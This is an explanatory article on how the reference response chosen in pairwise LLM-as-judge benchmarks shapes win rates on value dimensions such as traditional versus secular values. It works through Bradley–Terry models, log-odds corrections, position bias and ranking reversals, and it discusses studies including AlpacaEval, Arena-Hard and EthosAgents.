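# How the choice of reference response shapes win rates on value dimensions in alignment benchmarks

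## How a win rate against a reference response is computed

A request such as "write a letter of condolence" has no single correct answer that a program could check for, so developers measure how well a language model handles such requests by comparison. They collect a fixed set of prompts, have the model respond to each, and ask a judge to choose between that response and another response to the same prompt. The judge may be a person, but in most automatic benchmarks it is a second language model, which is faster and much cheaper.

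For each prompt, the judge usually compares every model's response with the same *reference response*, also called the baseline or anchor. A model's *win rate* is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its response to the reference, with a tie counted as half a win.

### From two responses to a percentage

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" to illustrate how users' values differ. Suppose the evaluated model's response wishes the person strength from their faith, while the reference response reminds them that healing takes time. The judge reads the prompt and both responses and returns a verdict. The evaluated response wins if the question is which response is more traditional, but loses if the question is which is more secular. If the question is simply which response is better, as in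 most benchmarks, either could win.

The benchmark turns each verdict into a number and averages over the prompts:

$$W(m,r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

Here *N* is the number of prompts, and *v<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the judge picks model *m*'s response to prompt *i* over the reference *r*, 0 if it picks the reference, and ½ if it declares a tie. Six wins, two ties and two losses on ten prompts give a win rate of 70%. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the model and the reference turns 70% into 30%. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) say in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that any correction to the score should preserve these two properties.

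Some published win rates differ from this plain share. AlpacaEval, the benchmark of 805 instructions that Dubois and colleagues study, averages the judge's probability of preferring the evaluated response, so a narrow preference adds less than a confident one. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, has its judge choose among five verdicts, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), Arena-Hard counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. A model with three strong wins and seven slight losses has a plain win rate of 30%, but this weighting gives it nine wins out of sixteen, or 56%.

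### Putting a value in the question

A value dimension is a scale between two opposed value orientations, called its poles. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived two such dimensions as the main lines of variation in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of what people consider important. In Zhang and colleagues' summary, the traditional versus secular-rational dimension contrasts religious and traditional beliefs with an emphasis on reason and social change, and the survival versus self-expression dimension contrasts economic and physical security with individual autonomy.

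To score responses on these dimensions, Zhang and colleagues built a judge on GPT-4o. Given two responses and the name of one value, it picks the response that fits that value better. On responses that the researchers had curated and labelled by hand, the judge was right 80 to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension. Those responses differed on the dimension by design, so the judge may well err more often on ordinary responses, where the differences are less clear.

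A win rate on a value dimension is calculated the same way as a win rate on quality, but the researcher has to decide what kind of reference response to use. Zhang and colleagues chose a *balanced response*, which falls between the two poles of the dimension. General benchmarks use a *default response*, which is whatever the reference model writes when not asked to express a particular value.

### Why the judge sees each pair twice

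Language-model judges have a position bias, meaning the order of the two responses can affect the verdict. If a judge picked the first response whenever the two were close, an evaluated response that always came first would win every close comparison. If the judge instead saw each close pair in both orders, the evaluated response would win once and lose once, and the prompt would count as half a win. For this reason, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats swapping the order as a necessary part of pairwise evaluation. Arena-Hard also judges each pair in both orders, so its 500 original prompts produce 1,000 judgments for each model.

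AlpacaEval judges each pair only once, with the two responses in random order. Position bias should largely cancel in the average over 805 instructions, but it remains in each individual verdict, which matters when examining the result for a particular prompt.

Even with swapping, a judge can give different verdicts on the same pair of responses when it is run again. Yorke ran GPT-4.1 as judge three times on the same 500 pairs, with the same instructions and at temperature zero, the least random setting. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but an average of 21.2% of prompts changed outcome (win, tie or loss) between any two runs. The overall scores stayed close because these changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards the evaluated model and 49 towards the reference.

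Even a one-point change can matter on a crowded leaderboard. The same model ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs when scored with Arena-Hard's own method alongside 27 other models. So if a model moves a few places under a new reference, the reference may not be the cause. The judge in these runs was assessing the quality of answers to coding and mathematics prompts, so the results don't measure how consistent a judge is when assessing a value.

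### What a fixed opponent saves

The obvious alternative to a fixed reference is a round-robin, which compares every model with every other. For *M* models and *N* prompts, Gao and colleagues count *NM*(*M* − 1) judgments when the judge sees every pair in both orders. The number of judgments therefore grows with the square of the number of models, whereas with a fixed reference it grows only in proportion to *M*.

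*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a realistic case of 22 models and 750 prompts. Comparing every model with one reference takes 22 × 750 = 16,500 comparisons, or 15,750 if the reference is not compared with itself. Comparing all 231 pairs of models takes 173,250, more than ten times as many. Both totals double if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

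The gap is wider still when a developer adds a 23rd model later. This takes 750 comparisons against a fixed reference, but 16,500 in a round-robin, because the new model must be compared with all 22 earlier ones. With a plain win rate, the earlier models' scores also stay the same, since none of them depends on which other models are included.

The developer gives up direct evidence of how any two evaluated models compare, because the judge never sees their responses side by side. The ranking then depends partly on which reference the benchmark's designers picked, and some references work much better than others.

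### Opponents, guides and starting points

The phrase "reference answer" has other, easily confused meanings in the same literature. Dubois and colleagues class AlpacaEval among "reference-free" methods, meaning that the judge has no correct answer to consult, although every AlpacaEval score depends on the outputs of a reference model.

A correct answer of that kind is a guide, which may well influence who wins but is not one of the responses being compared. Older metrics such as ROUGE measure how many words a response shares with a reference text. *HELM Instruct* (2024), an evaluation framework from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, lists these metrics separately from comparison with a reference model. Language-model judges can use guides too. In the evaluations for *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on training models with yes-or-no feedback, the judge for the benchmark MT Bench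 had human-verified reference answers for tasks that included code and mathematics. Arena-Hard's judge must write its own guide by answering the prompt before it looks for mistakes in the two responses. Yorke calls the judge's own answer the reference answer and the opponent the baseline.

In model training, "reference" often means a starting point. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a common training objective with an optional penalty for moving away from a "reference policy", typically the model before tuning. That model has no part in a win rate unless the tuned model is compared against it. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison after tuning models towards each pole of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. The original models' responses were therefore the reference responses, and the win rates describe how far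 tuning moved each model from where it began.

### The references in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Both benchmarks have changed their reference at least once.

| Version | Prompts | Model that wrote the reference responses | Order of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 | 805 | text-davinci-003 | random |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | random |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | both |
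| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | 500 | o3-mini | both |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing | 250 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | both |

The AlpacaEval documentation gives GPT-4 a win rate of 95.3% against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. On the version 2.0 leaderboard that Dubois and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4's win rate is 23.6%. It fell because version 2.0 compares responses against those of GPT-4 Turbo and uses a different judge. These two figures can't separate the effect of the reference from that of the judge, but they do show that a win rate means little unless the benchmark version is reported with it.

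Arena-Hard took its first 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes how Li, Chiang and colleagues filtered them from 200,000 user queries. A judge then compared each model with a strong baseline, GPT-4-0314, at a cost of about $20 per model. Version 2.0 split the benchmark and gave each part its own reference model, o3-mini for hard prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. In the results of Liu and colleagues, each scores exactly 50.0 on its own part, the score a reference must have against itself.

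Arena-Hard v2.0 is still in use. Yorke ran its hard prompts in October 2026 with o3-mini, a model from January 2025, as the reference. AlpacaEval's official leaderboard was last updated in December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a vendor's glossary page and so a weak source. The 2026 documentation of the toolkit EvalScope still lists GPT-4 Turbo as the reference for AlpacaEval and GPT-4-0314 as the reference for Arena-Hard v0.1. A score reported only as "Arena-Hard" could therefore come from any of three references.

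### From win rates to strengths

Chatbot Arena itself works without a fixed opponent. A visitor types any prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for one. A raw win rate would be misleading here, since it would depend on whom a model happened to meet. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, instead fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor *i* a single strength *s<sub>i</sub>* and derives the probability of a win from the difference between two strengths:

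$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

Equal strengths give a 50% win rate. Adding the same constant to every strength leaves win rates unchanged, so the scale needs a fixed point. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* sets one by holding Mixtral 8x7B at a score of 1114, and calls this "anchoring". The term can mislead, because this anchor shifts all the scores equally and cannot change their order.

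Li and colleagues also use the Bradley–Terry model for Arena-Hard, where every comparison involves the reference. In that setting, a plain fit ranks models in the same order as their win rates. If the reference's strength is set to zero, a model with win rate *W* has strength log(*W* / (1 − *W*)), which increases with *W*.

The fit can predict how often one model would beat another even if no judge has compared them. Suppose one model beats the reference 70% of the time and another beats it 60% of the time. Their strengths are about 0.85 and 0.41, and the formula gives the first a 61% chance of beating the second. This prediction depends entirely on the assumption that a single number per model is enough to determine the win probability for every pair.

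## What a win rate says about a value dimension

On a value dimension, a position can take the place of the strength in the Bradley–Terry model. Let *v* be where the evaluated response stands between traditional and secular-rational values, with larger numbers for more secular responses, and let *r* be where the reference response stands. The judge then picks the evaluated response as "more secular" with probability

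$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v-r)}}$$

Nobody observes *v* or *r* directly, and the zero of the scale is arbitrary, as it is for strengths. The unit depends on the judge. Two responses are one unit apart when the judge picks the more secular one 73% of the time, so a judge that picked it more often would place the same two responses further apart.

### Why the score is a distance

If this model is roughly right, a win rate measures how far a model stands from the reference. The argument is short:

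1. The judge's verdict on a prompt depends on the difference *v* − *r*.
2. The win rate averages these verdicts and contains no other information about the responses.
3. Moving the response and the reference by the same amount along the dimension leaves *v* − *r* unchanged.
4. So the same win rate fits any position the model might have, unless something else fixes the position of the reference.

The win rate may depend on more than the difference between *v* and *r*. If a judge separates moderate responses finely but treats all devout ones alike, the win rate also carries some information about absolute position. To extract that information, a researcher would first have to map the judge's behaviour along the whole scale, which takes responses whose positions are already known. If the researcher does know *r*, they can calculate *v* from the win rate, but any claim about where the model stands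 is then only as good as the evidence for *r*.

Suppose model A is at 1 on every prompt and model B is at 0. The table shows their win rates on "more secular" against three possible references.

| Position of the reference | Model A (at 1) | Model B (at 0) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 27% | 23 points |
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 23 points |
| −2 | 95% | 88% | 7 points |

Two models that differ on a value dimension can each score 50% if they are compared with different references. A score of 50% means that a model is similar to its reference on that dimension. The model is neutral only if the reference is neutral, and readers can't tell from the score whether it is.

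Both models easily beat the reference at −2, which is well towards the traditional pole. Model B's score rises from 27% to 88%, although its responses have not changed. If the judge were asked which response is more traditional, the two models would score 5% and 12%, and a reader might mistake them for strongly secular systems.

The distant reference also narrows the gap between models A and B from 23 percentage points to 7. On a benchmark of 100 prompts, that is a difference of about seven verdicts, which random variation could easily obscure.

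### What the log-odds recover

The squeezing comes from the curve in the formula. The logarithm that turned a win rate into a strength, known as the log-odds, can undo it:

$$\log\frac{W}{1-W}=v-r$$

Model A's log-odds against the references at 1, 0 and −2 are 0, 1 and 3. Model B's are −1, 0 and 2. The difference is 1 in each case because the reference's position, *r*, cancels out: (1 − *r*) − (0 − *r*) = 1. Two papers that report 73% against 50% and 95% against 88% could therefore describe the same pair of models. The correction gives the distance between A and B but not their positions, because it removes *r*.

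It also depends on the Bradley–Terry formula, which is a strong assumption because it fixes the size of preferences as well as their order. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example in which a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7. The formula then requires the judge to prefer A to C with probability of about 0.778. Real preferences don't have to follow the formula. An easy check is to have the judge compare A and B directly on a sample of prompts. For the models in the table, the positions predict that A wins 73% of the time. If A won 60%, the corrected gap would be unreliable.

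For the log-odds correction to be accurate on overall win rates, the models and the reference must also each keep the same position on every prompt. Suppose the reference is at −2 on half the prompts and at 2 on the other half, while model A stays at 1 and model B at 0. Model A wins 95% of the first half and 27% of the second, an average of 61%. Model B wins 88% and 12%, an average of 50%. The log-odds of these averages are 0.45 and 0, so the correction gives a gap of 0.45, although the models are 1 apart on every prompt.

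In principle, taking the log-odds of each comparison before averaging solves this problem. Zhang and Ranganath point out that, under the Bradley–Terry assumption, this average equals the model's mean score on the underlying scale, shifted by a constant that depends on the reference. In the example, A's log-odds are 3 and −1, with a mean of 1, and B's are 2 and −2, with a mean of 0, so the gap is again 1. But most benchmarks collect only one or two verdicts per prompt, and a single win or loss has infinite log-odds. A researcher would need many verdicts on each prompt, or a statistical model that estimates a separate reference position for each prompt. If the evaluated models' positions also shift from prompt to prompt, even their order can depend on the reference.

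Random errors by the judge also shrink the measured gap between models. If a judge reverses the verdict on a random 10% of pairs, however obvious the answer, the log-odds gap between A and B falls from 1 to 0.78 against the reference at 0. Against the reference at −2, it falls to 0.42, because the errors cap every win rate at 90% and both models are close to that limit. The correction is therefore safest when win rates are moderate, although it is also least needed then.

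### Quality has a better end

Because the formula isn't specific to values, a benchmark of general quality also measures distance from its reference, and its scores are compressed for the same reason. The two kinds of benchmark differ in how people can use the results.

People broadly agree that more accuracy is better, though they disagree about many other aspects of a good response, such as its length or tone. If one model beats a reference on accuracy 90% of the time and another beats it 60% of the time, the first is probably the better choice, however accurate the reference is. Readers can act on this comparison without knowing how accurate either model is in absolute terms.

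People disagree about the best point between traditional and secular values. Zhang and colleagues had 15,000 people in five countries choose among responses that expressed different values, and preferences within every country varied widely on both Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. Some of these people would prefer a model that wins 90% of comparisons on "more secular" to one that wins 60%, while others would prefer the 60% model. Many would find the 90% model too secular even if they thought the reference too traditional.

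A win rate keeps rising as a model moves away from the reference, even after the model passes the position the developer wants. If a developer wants responses at position 0 and the reference is at −2, the ideal model would score 88%. A model at about 2.6 would be far past the target, but it would score 99% and rank above the ideal model on a leaderboard. The developer could aim for 88% instead of 100%, but only after finding out the reference's position.

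Asking the judge which response is more traditional, instead of less, reverses the leaderboard, and neither order is more correct. Accuracy is different because a higher score is better. Experiments on quality can therefore show that the choice of reference compresses scores or changes rankings, but they can't show which reference is right for a value.

### Responses with no clear position

Under the position model, every response has a position on the dimension, but responses to many prompts have none. If a user asks for a conversion from miles to kilometres, neither of two competent responses will mention religion, so a judge comparing them on that dimension can only declare a tie or guess.

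Prompts that are irrelevant to a value pull the win rate towards 50%. If a model wins 90% of the comparisons on 60 relevant prompts and half of those on 40 irrelevant ones, its overall score is 74%. A model that leans much less strongly towards the value, but does so on every prompt, could get the same score. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues faced a similar problem when they sorted texts into value categories for *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a system for measuring and steering the values in model responses. A panel of seven language models voted on each text. When the panel disagreed too much, it voted again with "neutral" as an option, and the researchers stopped sorting any text for which neutral won a majority. A value benchmark could give its judge the same option and report the share of neutral verdicts beside the win rate.

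Removing prompts that seem irrelevant in advance would be riskier. Kim and colleagues found that instructions to express a value worked about as well on unrelated queries as on related ones. A model tuned to be traditional might add a blessing to a travel itinerary, and a benchmark without travel prompts would miss it.

A reference that refuses to answer creates a different problem. "I can't help with that" is neither secular nor traditional, so nearly any response with some content might look both more secular and more traditional than the refusal. This is impossible under the position model, because the win rates for "more secular" and "more traditional" must add up to 100%. Asking the judge both questions therefore tests whether the position model applies. If a model wins 80% on each, the judge is reacting to how much the responses express values at all, and neither figure measures a position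 between the poles. This is an inference from the position model, not an experimental result, but the test requires only a second run of the judge.

A reference response that hedges is easier to place on a value dimension than one that refuses. A reference that presents religious and secular views of grief without choosing between them may well belong near the middle, but so may a bland note of sympathy that mentions neither. A single number cannot show whether a response expresses both poles or neither. The word "balanced" covers both cases, though a religious reader may welcome the first response and find the second empty.

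The alternative is to treat the poles as separate scales. Kim and colleagues score a response on one value at a time, so it can score high on two values that conflict. Models asked to express two opposed values at once tended to favour one. When asked to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, they typically scored much lower on one, while the other score fell less or even rose slightly. A single scale from conformity to hedonism would have recorded only the net result. Their method still reduces each value to one number, which they acknowledge is a deliberate simplification.

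### What different references let a researcher conclude

A win rate measures how far a model is from the reference responses, so its meaning depends on which references are used. For example, if a tuned model wins 73% of comparisons on "more secular", its responses were judged more secular than the reference responses in 73% of comparisons.

If the reference is the same model before tuning, the win rate measures how tuning changed the model. Both sets of responses come from the same prompts and, ideally, the same settings, so tuning is the only systematic difference between them. Where their training data came from responses written under a particular system prompt and length limit, Zhang and colleagues gave both the original and the tuned model that prompt and limit. With this reference, a score of 73% means that tuning moved the model about one unit towards the secular pole.

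A win rate against the model's own original doesn't show where the tuned model ended up. One developer may move a model from 2 to 3 while another moves a model from −2 to −1. Both report 73%, yet the models finish four units apart, and the second is still more traditional than the first was before tuning. A table that ranks several tuned models by wins over their own originals therefore ranks them by how far they moved. How far a model moved isn't always a fair measure of the tuning method. Kim and colleagues subtracted the default response's score from the steered one and found that when models already endorsed a value strongly by default, as they did with security, most of the shifts were downwards, because there was little room above. Their charts show the default score beside the steered ones, so a reader can see both the movement and the starting point.

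If the reference is a rival company's model, a 73% win rate means that this model is more secular than the rival on these prompts. The difference can no longer be attributed to tuning, because the two models may differ in training data, size and much else. The result may matter to a customer choosing between them, but both could be strongly secular or strongly traditional. It also applies to only one version of the rival, and a later version may be more or less secular.

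When the reference is a balanced response, the win rate shows which side of a midpoint the model falls on. This is closer to what people usually want to know about a model's values, but somebody has to choose the midpoint. If one research team writes its balanced responses one unit further towards the secular pole than another team does, a model that scores 50% for the second team, and so looks balanced, will score 27% for the first and look traditional. Neither team has made a measurement error. A team can at least check with its judge that each balanced response falls between clear examples of the two poles, and it should publish the responses so that others can disagree with them.

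The meaning of a win rate varies most when the reference is human-written, because it depends on who wrote the reference. Against one author's responses, 73% means "more secular than this author". Against responses drawn at random from a representative group, 73% is something like a percentile, because on a typical prompt the judge finds the model more secular than a randomly chosen member of the group 73% of the time. That number would be informative for a national audience but expensive to obtain. A survey like Zhang and colleagues', in which people pick their favourite among machine-written responses, cannot supply it because the participants don't write anything. Human and machine responses also differ in length and style, and the judge may react to those differences.

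### The case for the default response

A fixed default response from the model itself is still the right reference for testing whether tuning changed the model's responses. Replacing it with a balanced response would make that evaluation worse.

The model's default response is a better reference than a balanced one for measuring whether tuning moved the model. A balanced reference would introduce a disputed midpoint that this measurement doesn't need. It might also be far from the model's position, where the curve is flatter and a real change would shift the win rate by only a few percentage points. The default starts at distance zero, where the curve is steepest and a small movement has its largest effect on the score. If tuning did nothing, the two sets of responses come from the same distribution and the expected win rate is exactly 50%. Zhang and colleagues could therefore read scores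 near 50% after tuning on ordinary preference data as a failure to move the models, even though the models' default responses lean secular. The default is also what users would have received without the tuning, so the comparison describes a difference they might notice.

Zhang and Ranganath offer a more general defence of win rates. They ask which scores for a model can rest on preference data alone, and they impose two requirements. For a single prompt, response and opponent, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the response. When many comparisons are combined, each must count in proportion to how often its prompt, response and opponent occur. They prove that the only scores that meet both requirements are win rates against a stated opponent, or variants that rescale each preference probability with an increasing function before averaging. Any opponent fits this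 framework, including the default response.

The proof supports using win rates, but not reading them as positions on the value dimension. A win rate is defined relative to a reference response, which the researcher has to specify. Converting it to a position requires an assumption that the comparisons don't contain, such as where the midpoint lies.

### EthosAgents and its unmodified opponent

The evaluation in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters in practice. The paper introduced EthosAgents, a method for making responses to medical dilemmas reflect a wider range of values without retraining any model. For each dilemma, one language model invents six personas with contrasting moral outlooks, another writes a comment from each persona's point of view, and the main model combines the comments into a response.

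Annotators compared EthosAgents' responses with those of the unmodified model on 100 scenarios from VITAL, a collection of health-related dilemmas and survey questions. For each scenario, they saw the two responses anonymously and chose the one that better reflected pluralistic values, or called a tie. EthosAgents won 88 comparisons, tied 3 and lost 9, a win rate of 89.5% when a tie counts as half a win. With GPT-4 as the judge, it won 94, tied 1 and lost 5, a win rate of 94.5%.

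The scale here runs from responses with a single moral perspective to responses with many. Unlike the traditional-versus-secular scale, it has a direction the researchers prefer, which makes it a little more like a quality scale. Because the reference is the default response, the win rates show that, in these judges' view, EthosAgents made the responses more pluralistic than the defaults, but not that the responses are pluralistic overall.

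The paper's examples suggest that the reference response was sometimes very easy to beat. For the scenario "Refusing the COVID-19 vaccine for purely political reasons", the unmodified model wrote a first-person speech defending the refusal. EthosAgents' response discussed libertarian, utilitarian, communitarian and other perspectives by name, but almost any discussion of the dilemma would be more pluralistic than the speech.

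Zhong and colleagues also used a separate language model to estimate what share of the relevant values, rights and duties each response covered, which is closer to measuring a position than a win rate is. VITAL lists these values, rights and duties for each scenario. For an abortion that would save the mother's life, the list has nine entries, including autonomy, the right to life and the duty to provide appropriate care.

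| Main model | Coverage, unmodified | Coverage, EthosAgents |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.76% | 23.11% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.60% | 30.17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.41% | 44.27% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.93% | 25.44% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.35% | 22.32% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.29% | 42.73% |
| ChatGPT | 26.70% | 21.14% |

Even the best result covers less than half of the listed items. With Gemma-7B and ChatGPT, the unmodified model covered more of them than EthosAgents did, although the paper describes the unmodified model as a lower bound on performance. A reader who saw only the 89.5% win rate would be unlikely to guess either fact.

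The two measures can't be matched exactly, because Zhong and colleagues don't say which main model wrote the 100 pairs of responses. They may also capture different things. In the annotators' judgments, EthosAgents had a harder time beating Modular Pluralism, a rival method, than beating the unmodified model. It won 73 comparisons against Modular Pluralism and tied 19. Yet Modular Pluralism covered fewer of the listed values than the unmodified model for six of the seven main models. Perhaps the comparison used the seventh, LLaMA3-8B, or perhaps people who look for pluralism respond to a visible weighing of perspectives, which a count of values would miss.

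For three of the six models with a reported 95% confidence interval, the coverage score in the table lies outside the interval. The human verdicts, 88 wins out of 100, are also weaker evidence than they may seem. Both annotators were co-authors of the paper, and a list of named moral perspectives is easy to recognise even without a label. Their agreement was modest, at 0.378 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *VISPA* (2026), a later paper on a method for selecting and activating values inside a model, used a similar comparison with two annotators from outside the project. Using outside annotators addresses the conflict of interest, but the verdicts are still relative to the systems the researchers chose as opponents.

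## When changing the reference changes the ranking

Changing the reference sometimes reverses the order of two models. If each model held the same position on the value dimension for every prompt, a new reference could change only the size of the gap between them. One cause of reversals is averaging, because models' positions vary by prompt and the reference affects how much each prompt counts. Another is intransitive judging, where the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A more consistent judge would prevent these cycles on individual prompts but not the reversals caused by averaging.

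### A reversal with a consistent judge

Suppose a benchmark of traditional versus secular values has two prompts, one about prayer in schools and one about caring for elderly parents. Model A is strongly secular on school prayer, with a score of 3, and mildly traditional on elderly parents, with a score of −1. Model B is mildly secular on both, with a score of 0.8 on each. The judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly on each prompt.

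| Position of the reference | A on school prayer | A on elderly parents | A overall | B overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 69% |
| 2 | 73% | 5% | 39% | 23% |

B leads by 8 points when the reference is at 0, but A leads by 16 when the reference is at 2. If the judge compares the two models directly, A wins 52% of the time.

The judge consistently rates A more secular on school prayer and B more secular on elderly parents. The reference changes only the size of these differences. With the reference at 0, A leads by 26 points on school prayer and trails by 42 on elderly parents. With the reference at 2, A leads by 50 points on school prayer and trails by 18 on elderly parents.

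The win-rate curve flattens away from the reference, so a reference at 0 clearly separates −1 from 0.8, but 0.8 and 3 both beat it comfortably. A reference at 2 clearly separates 0.8 from 3, but −1 and 0.8 both usually lose to it.

In this example, the ranking switches when the reference passes about 0.65. Nearly every response beats a very traditional reference, so a model does best by avoiding the occasional traditional response. When the reference is very secular, nearly every response loses, and a model gains most from producing the occasional very secular one. Which of these models is "more secular" depends on how much weight a strong leaning on one topic gets relative to a mild leaning on several. Choosing a reference sets that weighting without any discussion of it.

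Adding more prompts doesn't help, because 500 prompts like each of these would give the same percentages. Statisticians call the underlying property of logistic curves non-collapsibility. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *OSCAR*, a paper on correcting rankings for position bias, averaging over one influence on an outcome can change the estimated effect of another, even when the two are independent.

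Comparing mean positions would put A ahead by 0.2 under any reference, but it requires a reliable estimate of position for each prompt. Reporting win rates by topic is easier, and would show with both references that A is more secular on school prayer and B is more secular on elderly parents.

### A cycle from three parts of one value

Transitivity can also fail on a single prompt. Self-expression values have several parts, including concern for the environment, support for gender equality and participation in public decisions. Suppose three responses to a question about running a town have these scores:

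| Response | Environment | Gender equality | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose also that the judge prefers whichever response leads on two of the three parts. Y beats X on gender equality and participation. X beats Z on the environment and gender equality. Z beats Y on the environment and participation.

Suppose Y beats X, X beats Z, and Z beats Y in direct comparisons. With X as the reference, Y wins and Z loses, so the benchmark ranks Y above Z, although Z beats Y directly. Using Y as the reference puts Z above X, and using Z puts X above Y, which also contradict the direct comparisons. No reference can recover a true order of the three responses, because the preferences form a cycle and no such order exists. Condorcet described the same kind of cycle in the eighteenth century for elections, where majorities of voters can prefer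 A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The cycle depends on the judge's rule. Each response has a total score of 6, so a judge that added the scores would call every comparison a tie. The cycle also requires responses that are stronger on one part of the value and weaker on another. If the response strongest on the environment were usually strongest on gender equality and participation too, cycles would be rare. The example gives a reason to expect cycles on broad values, but it doesn't show that they occur.

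The closest evidence comes from document search, where a judge decides which of two documents is more relevant to a query. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) summarises earlier studies that linked intransitive judgments to smaller judge models and to complex or subjective tasks. Intransitive judgments also arise when a document can be relevant to a query in several valid ways. A broad value is similar because a response can express it in several ways, but this is only an analogy.

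In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest a related reason why judgments of quality are inconsistent, which is that a judge may apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. They call this "situational preference". When they had judges write a rubric first, inconsistency when the two answers in a pair were swapped fell by 16.1%, and violations of a consistent overall ranking fell by 11.0%. An instruction that names the parts of a value and states how to weigh them might similarly reduce inconsistency on a value benchmark.

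Averaging win rates over prompts can also create a cycle between models. Suppose that each of three prompts involves only one part of the value, so the judge compares responses to each prompt on a single scale, and that its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The overall win rates can still form a cycle in which model Y beats model X, X beats model Z, and Z beats Y, each 53% of the time. Such a cycle therefore doesn't prove that the judge was inconsistent on any prompt.

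### Measuring non-transitivity on AlpacaEval

The main experiment on this problem concerns general quality. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare every pair of 20 models on their responses to AlpacaEval's instructions, so that each model could serve as the reference. GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of responses twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its preference probabilities. They also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on selected groups of three models.

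Their hard measure is the share of prompts on which the three verdicts within such a group don't fit any ranking. They counted a preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, so the measure includes cases in which A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C, as well as full cycles.

Their soft measure also takes account of the strength of preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add up along a chain:

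$$\log\frac{P_{AC}}{1-P_{AC}}=\log\frac{P_{AB}}{1-P_{AB}}+\log\frac{P_{BC}}{1-P_{BC}}$$

Here *P<sub>AC</sub>* is the probability that the judge prefers A to C, so any two comparisons predict the third. Xu and colleagues measured how far each observed preference was from its prediction using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They averaged the result over the three pairs. A judge that prefers A to C, but less strongly than the other comparisons imply, passes the hard test but gets a soft score above zero.

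| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, hard | GPT-4-Turbo, soft | GPT-3.5-Turbo, hard | GPT-3.5-Turbo, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (all far apart) | 3.98% | 0.112 | 21.37% | 0.265 |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 5.96% | 0.134 | 22.48% | 0.259 |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first two close) | 3.98% | 0.122 | 22.86% | 0.263 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all close) | 8.45% | 0.143 | 20.87% | 0.263 |

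GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when all three models were close in quality. Each row covers only one group of models, but Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with this judge across every group of three among the 20. GPT-3.5-Turbo was much less consistent, and about equally so in all four cases.

The hard figures depend heavily on the rule for ties. In the group of close models, GPT-4-Turbo's 8.45% is 68 of 805 prompts, and the count falls to 23 without the tie band. GPT-3.5-Turbo's count falls from 168 to 16.

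Transitivity violations that involve ties are often harmless. Suppose three responses stand at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 on a value dimension, and the judge can't detect differences smaller than 0.5. It will call each neighbouring pair a tie but prefer the response at 0.8 to the one at 0. These verdicts violate transitivity even though each response has a clear position. If the middle response is the reference, the other two both tie with it and get the same score, so the ranking no longer separates them, but it doesn't reverse their order.

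### How much the rankings moved

Xu and colleagues produced 20 rankings, one for each reference. Only four of the 20 models (20%) kept the same rank in every list. Between any two lists, an average of 61% kept their rank, so about eight models moved.

These figures show that the choice of reference affects the ranking, but not by how much. A model that drops one place counts the same as a model that drops ten, and two nearly equal models can swap places because of a few verdicts. Some ranks would also change if the reference stayed the same, as they did in Yorke's repeated runs.

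In a later experiment with DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that rankings from single references agreed fairly well with a ranking from all pairs, with Kendall correlations of 0.818 to 0.957 across 22 references. If no models are tied, each reference put between 5 and 21 of the 231 pairs of models in a different order from the all-pairs ranking.

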